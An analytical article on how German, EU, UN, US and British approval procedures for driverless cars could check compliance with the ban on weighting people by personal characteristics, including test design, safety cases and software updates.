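German and EU law both forbid a driverless car to weigh people by personal characteristics when danger to human life is unavoidable. An authority must approve such a car before it can go on the road, so approval is the obvious time to check whether it complies. In Germany, the manufacturer must declare that the car complies. The EU requires extensive evidence that the car is safe, but does not require manufacturers to submit a comparison of how it treats different groups of people.

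### The manufacturer's declaration in Germany

A driverless car needs three official decisions in Germany. The KBA, the federal vehicle authority, grants the vehicle an operating permit, a regional authority approves the area where it will drive, and a registration office registers it. The ban on weighting, letter (c) of section 1e(2), is one of the technical conditions for the operating permit.

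The bill that the Bundesregierung sent to parliament in 2021 requires the manufacturer to make a binding declaration, to the KBA and in the operating manual, that the vehicle meets all the conditions of section 1e(2). Under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the application must also contain a declaration that the vehicle weighs risks as section 3(8) requires. Section 3(8) refers back to the same part of the Act, so the manufacturer declares compliance with letter (c) twice.

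The Bundesregierung explained in its memorandum that the UN was still working on technical rules for automated vehicles and that authorities could not yet check everything. To avoid slowing the technology down, the manufacturer's declaration would be enough "for a transitional period" wherever a technical requirement could not yet be checked. The memorandum gives no end date for this period. Letter (c) could plausibly fall under this exception, since nobody can yet prove that a camera-based network ignores a pedestrian's age or gender.

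The KBA must revoke the permit if a declaration is incorrect or incomplete, or if the vehicle no longer meets section 1e(2). But someone first has to show that the declaration is false, which is difficult because the Act leaves open what it means for a system to "provide for" a weighting. A manufacturer that takes this to cover only deliberate design can sincerely declare compliance after searching its source code for an age factor. Another might sign the same declaration after running 30,000 matched pairs of scenes, and a reader could not tell from the wording which check each had done.

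### Tests from the manufacturer's own catalogue

A declaration alone is not enough for a permit under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr. The KBA grants the permit only if the car actually meets section 3(8) and the requirements in Annex 1. The test procedure works like this:

1. The manufacturer submits a catalogue of test scenarios, along with a safety concept and a description of how the vehicle functions.
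2. It justifies to the KBA why the tests cover enough scenarios, parameters and environmental conditions.
3. The KBA selects scenarios from the catalogue that suit the intended operating area.
4. The KBA, or an expert body it appoints, tests the car in real traffic and supplements this with simulation and track tests.
5. The testers compare the results with the pass criteria in Annex 1.

Annex 1 also calls for at least a simulation test of every requirement in the ordinance that is relevant to the operating area. Because section 3(8) incorporates letter (c), the ban on weighting arguably has to be tested too. Against this reading, Annex 1 contains no pass criterion for unequal treatment, and the ordinance names no personal traits. The pass criteria concern collisions, distances and lane changes. For example, at every speed at which it drives itself, the car must avoid hitting pedestrians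 who cross at up to 7 km/h. A car that always stopped much closer to children than to adults would still pass.

The minimum number of tests is also low for this purpose. Testers must try at least three combinations of parameters for each scenario that the safety concept identifies as dangerous. Finding no difference in three matched pairs would rule out only failure rates above about 63%.

If the manufacturer describes pedestrians in the catalogue only by their position and speed, the KBA will find no pair of scenarios that differ only in who the pedestrian is. It can solve this by demanding any further information it needs for the approval procedure. It can also attach conditions to a permit at any time, and when it later monitors vehicles on the market, it can demand access to their software and algorithms. For a learned policy, this access is useful mainly for running the network on scenes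 the manufacturer has never seen.

The KBA therefore has the power to investigate discrimination, but no provision specifically requires it to make the comparison. It also needs staff who can do the work. In 2021 the German federal government expected the KBA's new duties to cost about €900,000 a year in staff, enough for perhaps ten specialists.

Some unequal treatment could also arise from where the cars drive. Before approving an operating area, the regional authority must find that the cars will not endanger people significantly more than local traffic already does. As part of this step, it could examine a route past a care home or a school for the blind, since a citywide average would reveal little about the risk there.

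### Coverage evidence without personal data

When a manufacturer justifies the coverage of its tests, Annex 1 requires a validation or other evidence based on "non-personal data". The conflict between this requirement and the trait labels needed to compare groups is smaller than it appears, because European data protection law defines personal data as data that relate to an identifiable person. A table stating that a fleet passed 900,000 adults and 40,000 children is not personal data, although a street video that shows people's faces usually is.

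A manufacturer may therefore include group totals in its evidence. But someone first has to label the people in the video, and labels for ethnic origin or disability can fall into categories of data with special legal protection. A cautious manufacturer might decide not to label people at all, and then it couldn't show whether its tests cover enough wheelchair users.

One solution is for the car to classify people itself, delete the images and transmit only totals. The totals would contain the classifier's errors, so the manufacturer would have to measure these separately. Very small totals can also identify someone. If a shuttle in a village meets one wheelchair user at the same stop every morning, a count for that stop is effectively a record of her movements. The manufacturer would therefore have to combine figures from several areas.

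Staged tests avoid most of these problems because they can use dummies, simulated pedestrians or volunteers. The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr permits dummies if they match real road users in every property that is relevant to the sensors. Staged tests can show whether a car treats a child and an adult alike, but not how often it meets either on the road.

### The EU's documents and tests

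*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, travel between two fixed hubs or park themselves. Annex II contains the performance requirements, and Annex III describes how authorities assess them. Authorities may test any requirement in Annex II, including the ban on weighting.

The most relevant document the manufacturer must submit is a list of all the variables the system uses as inputs, with a description of how each affects the car's behaviour. If a modular planner had an input for age, the list would have to include it, so the list is essentially a check for trait blindness. For an end-to-end network, the main input is the camera image, and fully describing how the image affects the steering would mean describing the entire network. In practice, a manufacturer might write that the system uses camera images to detect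 road users and respond to them, which is true but doesn't help check for trait blindness.

The manufacturer must also explain the software architecture, show how it arrived at the system's decision logic, and analyse hazards, including those from decisions in emergency manoeuvres. It may keep confidential analyses on its own premises, but inspectors can examine them there. The authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has implemented it.

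Unlike the German declaration, the statement the manufacturer signs does not mention the ban. It affirms that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines such a risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. An overall level can hide a disadvantage for one group:

| Injuries on the same journeys | Human drivers | Automated cars |
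|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 | 50 |
| Children | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The automated cars in this example reduce injuries by 30% but injure twice as many children. The regulation partly guards against this, because the manufacturer must also show that risk does not increase in any safety-relevant scenario. This requirement would expose the problem if "child crosses the road" were a separate scenario. If the manufacturer tested only "pedestrian crosses the road", fewer injuries to adults could offset the additional injuries to children.

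Fixed thresholds can also protect some groups better than others. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a clearly visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. An adult walking at 1.4 metres per second is moving at 5.04 km/h, and a running child can reach 10 km/h. The requirement therefore covers many older people but not running children. Germany's limit of 7 km/h covers most walking adults, but still not running children.

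The regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that the car might have to detect, and it requires manufacturers of self-parking systems to pay special attention to children and prams. For crossing pedestrians, it suggests tests by Euro NCAP, a car safety organisation, as guidance, including one in which a child dummy emerges from behind parked cars. These provisions can reveal that a car fails to protect children, but they do not involve comparing how it treats a child with how it treats an adult.

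Near the ban, the European Commission also recommended that the car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account. Reading vulnerability narrowly fits the law better, because the regulation adopts the definitions of an earlier EU law, in which vulnerable road users are mainly pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. On this reading, the car can take into account that a cyclist has no bodywork around her, whatever her age. If vulnerability also included frailty, a planner could use age to estimate injuries and steer towards the younger of two people.

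### The smallest person a parking system must detect

In March 2026, the EU amended these rules through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which leaves the ban on weighting unchanged and adds detailed requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space and parks itself. Under the earlier scheme, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The amendment is a step towards lifting this limit for cars with these parking systems.

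A parking system may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people in its path. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and check that the car stops.

This is a practical way to protect a group that cameras often miss. It sets a minimum standard for the person who is hardest to detect, so nobody has to label passers-by or compare groups. It also prevents a car from passing by detecting everyone equally badly, which a comparison would allow.

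The manufacturer chooses the size of the test dummy. If it specifies one 1.2 metres tall, the tests will not show whether the car stops for a toddler of 80 centimetres. The European Commission lets the approval authority set the pass criteria and request extra scenarios, so a careful authority could insist on a smaller dummy. It could also vary the clothing and lighting, because a tall person in dark clothes may be harder to detect than a small one in a yellow raincoat.

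A similar minimum would work for cars on public roads. An authority could require every car to detect a small child, a wheelchair user and an adult in dark clothes early enough to stop from 50 km/h. The car would then less often have to choose between them, though this would not prove that it gives their lives equal weight.

### What the guidance accepts as evidence

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has published guidance on how to show compliance, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024). It describes "acceptable means of compliance", which are optional for manufacturers. The section of Annex II that contains the ban has only this entry: "No guidance included in this document as regards this paragraph." The same sentence appears under each of the first six sections of Annex II, so the omission is not specific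 to the ban. Even so, two authorities could demand completely different evidence of compliance with the ban.

The guidance is much more detailed on overall safety.

| Requirement | Evidence the guidance accepts | Could it reveal unequal treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| No unreasonable risk overall | Deaths, injuries or collisions per hour, kilometre or trip, or another measure the manufacturer justifies | Only if the manufacturer separates the groups |
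| Acceptable risk in rare conditions | Simulated scenarios weighted by frequency, replays of whole recorded journeys, or road tests that measure separate causes of failure | Only if the data include people's traits |
| Description of the car's behaviour | An account of each element and the logic that determines its performance | Yes for written rules, hardly for a network |
| No weighting by personal characteristics | No guidance | Depends on the authority |

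The manufacturer chooses the measure of safety, the acceptable level and the human-driven services it compares its car to. The regulation's example of an acceptable level is one death per ten million hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year would cause an average of 0.75 deaths a year. Reaching 20 deaths would take about 27 years, and 20 would still be too few to compare age groups reliably. Evidence of equal treatment therefore has to come from more frequent events, such as late braking or missed detections.

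Ciuffo and colleagues list the EU's road accident database and a French one as sources for the human benchmark. Both record the age and gender of people injured in crashes, so a manufacturer could set separate benchmarks for children, older people and other adults. The guidance warns that crash data is already difficult to break down by the conditions in which a particular car will drive. Splitting the data by age as well would leave fewer crashes in each group, and the manufacturer would also need to know how many people of each age the human drivers had passed.

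### The case for outcome-based rules

Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe how driving software must work. The German government left the term "system limits" undefined in its bill so that the law could cover vehicles with different abilities. It also argued that a general rule suits dilemma situations better than a list of cases, which would always be incomplete. A rule about cost functions would become useless once a manufacturer replaced its planner with a neural network, whereas a duty to stop for a pedestrian applies to both.

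This approach works well when a single test can show whether the car achieved the required outcome, but less well for the ban on weighting, because a single outcome cannot show whether someone's age affected the decision. An outcome-based rule would need a measurable result for the ban too, such as a maximum difference in risk between two scenes that differ only in a person's age. The EU regulation does not define such a result or include a detailed inspection of the network, so it uses neither of the two ways an authority could check compliance.

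An authority could specify which scenes to compare, how large a difference it will tolerate and how many pairs it expects, and let manufacturers decide how to build a car that passes. The costs would be modest for a company that already runs millions of simulated scenarios, but the authority would have to defend its tolerance publicly.

### The UN, the United States and Britain

The UN has two new regulations for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. A global technical regulation, dated 24 June 2026, can also serve countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN approach combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and reports on how the cars perform in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

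Each of these four elements could contribute to a check for unequal treatment. Auditors could ask who in the company is responsible for finding such treatment, the safety case could contain the argument that the car treats people alike, testers could try to refute it, and reports from the road could reveal groups left out of the tests.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal road safety agency does not approve vehicles before sale. It can investigate defects afterwards and order recalls. Evidence that a car treated one group worse would therefore be more likely to come from crash reports or a lawsuit than from a federal check before sale.

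Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 introduces an authorisation system under which a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Equality Act 2010 also requires public authorities in Britain to consider equality when they carry out their functions, which gives them a legal reason to ask how a car's driving affects people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and people with disabilities.

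### How far the AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. Its detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not directly apply to AI covered by vehicle type-approval law, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

One of these requirements would be useful here, namely that developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could affect people's safety or lead to unlawful discrimination. The documents that the European Commission currently requires for driverless vehicles must describe the manufacturer's data processing only if the software keeps learning. A network that finished learning before approval is exempt, although its training data could contain the same biases.

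Requiring manufacturers to examine the data would give authorities a record of the findings, but it would not show whether the finished car complies with the ban. A developer could balance the number of children and adults in its images and still produce a network that brakes later for children.

### Tesla's application

Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the company calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is an example of a learned driving policy under European review. Tesla applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. It sought exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's general type-approval regulation for functions that did not fit the existing rules. The German federal government explained in 2021 that this article allows exemptions for new technologies, but that the Commission has to authorise these exemptions.

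Each country's authority can provisionally accept such a system before the Commission decides. Eleven had done so by mid-November 2026, while EU-wide approval was still pending.

An applicant under Article 39 must show with test results that its technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require. It can do this without explaining how a network reaches each decision. This makes approval possible for a system like Tesla's, but the authority then depends heavily on choosing the right tests.

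The ban on weighting people does not apply to driver assistance. If the software brakes late for an older pedestrian, the driver is supposed to intervene. This protects the pedestrian, but it also makes crash statistics a poor guide to how the software treats older people. The software might react late a hundred times without a crash because drivers intervened each time. Records of interventions would be more informative if they included who was in front of the car.

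Such records would be especially useful if Tesla applied to run the same kind of network without a driver. The ban would then apply, and the authority would have to rely on tests because it could learn very little about the network from the required list of inputs.

### A safety case for equal treatment

A manufacturer could address the personal-features rule in a separate branch of its safety case. The branch needs a precise main claim, such as "When danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, the car's choice of path does not depend on anyone's personal characteristics, except through forecasts of how people will move." The manufacturer would also have to say where the claim applies, for example on city streets at up to 50 km/h.

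The table gives one possible structure. The numbers are illustrative.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed a preference into the software | Inspection of inputs, cost functions, training rewards and labelling instructions | The network may have learned a preference from its data |
| The car treats matched people alike | 30,000 simulated pairs that end in unavoidable danger, and 300 pairs on a test track | Rare failures, and differences between simulated and real people |
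| Forecasts do not conceal a preference | Comparison of forecasts with what people of each group actually did | Few observations of some groups |
| The car detects every group in time to react | Detection distances by age, gender, skin colour and disability, by day and night | Wrong labels and unusual clothing |
| The fail-safe path ignores personal characteristics | Code inspection, or a proof that it uses only positions and speeds | Errors in those positions and speeds |

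The second sub-claim matters most for an end-to-end network. An inspector should add pairs that the manufacturer has never seen. If none of 3,000 such pairs showed a difference above the tolerance, the inspector could independently rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000.

The third sub-claim is easy to test only if the software produces separate forecasts. Without them, the manufacturer would have to rely on scenes where nobody has time to move. These cover only some dilemma situations, and the manufacturer should state that limitation in the safety case.

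A fail-safe path can reduce reliance on the network. Suppose it takes over in 95% of unavoidable dangers, and the network treats people unequally in 2% of the remaining cases. If the fail-safe path treats everyone alike, the overall rate of unequal treatment is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. This calculation fails if the network and the fail-safe path both rely on a perception module that misplaces children by half a metre. The safety case must therefore examine perception separately and cannot count the two as independent protections.

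The authority would still have to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. A manufacturer should not be able to offset a bad result in one row with good results in others, because a thorough code inspection does not protect a child whom the car detects too late. If one sub-claim fails, the manufacturer must fix the problem or restrict where the car drives.

### Checking again after an update

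Under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the KBA must consent to any change to a driverless vehicle after approval before use. Read literally, this covers every newly trained network. The European Commission requires manufacturers to identify the approved software version and to have a certified process for managing updates. They must also report changes to individual sensors for further assessment, which matters because a new camera may detect people in dark clothes better or worse than the old one.

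When the manufacturer reruns the simulated pairs for a new version, it should compare the results with a fixed limit, because comparing them only with the previous version would allow small differences to add up. If each update could add 5 centimetres to the difference in how much room the car gives younger and older cyclists, that difference could reach half a metre after ten updates.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a manufacturer releases twelve versions a year and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating discrimination, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. The manufacturer could repeat a failed test with new pairs and reject the version only if it fails again. This lowers the yearly chance of wrongly rejecting a version to about 3%. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that both detect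 it is only 64%. The second test should therefore be much larger than the first.

Events on the road can provide new test cases. If a car brakes late for a woman with a walking frame, engineers can reconstruct the scene and run it with a younger woman, with a man, and without the walking frame. They should add these versions to the tests for all later software, along with variations they keep out of the training data.

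Germany's requirement of prior consent can delay urgent repairs. A manufacturer that discovers its cars detect children too late cannot send out a better network until the KBA consents. While the KBA examines the update, the manufacturer can limit the cars' speed or take them off the road. A prepared set of matched pairs would shorten this wait, because the KBA could quickly check whether the update helps children without putting anyone else in more danger.
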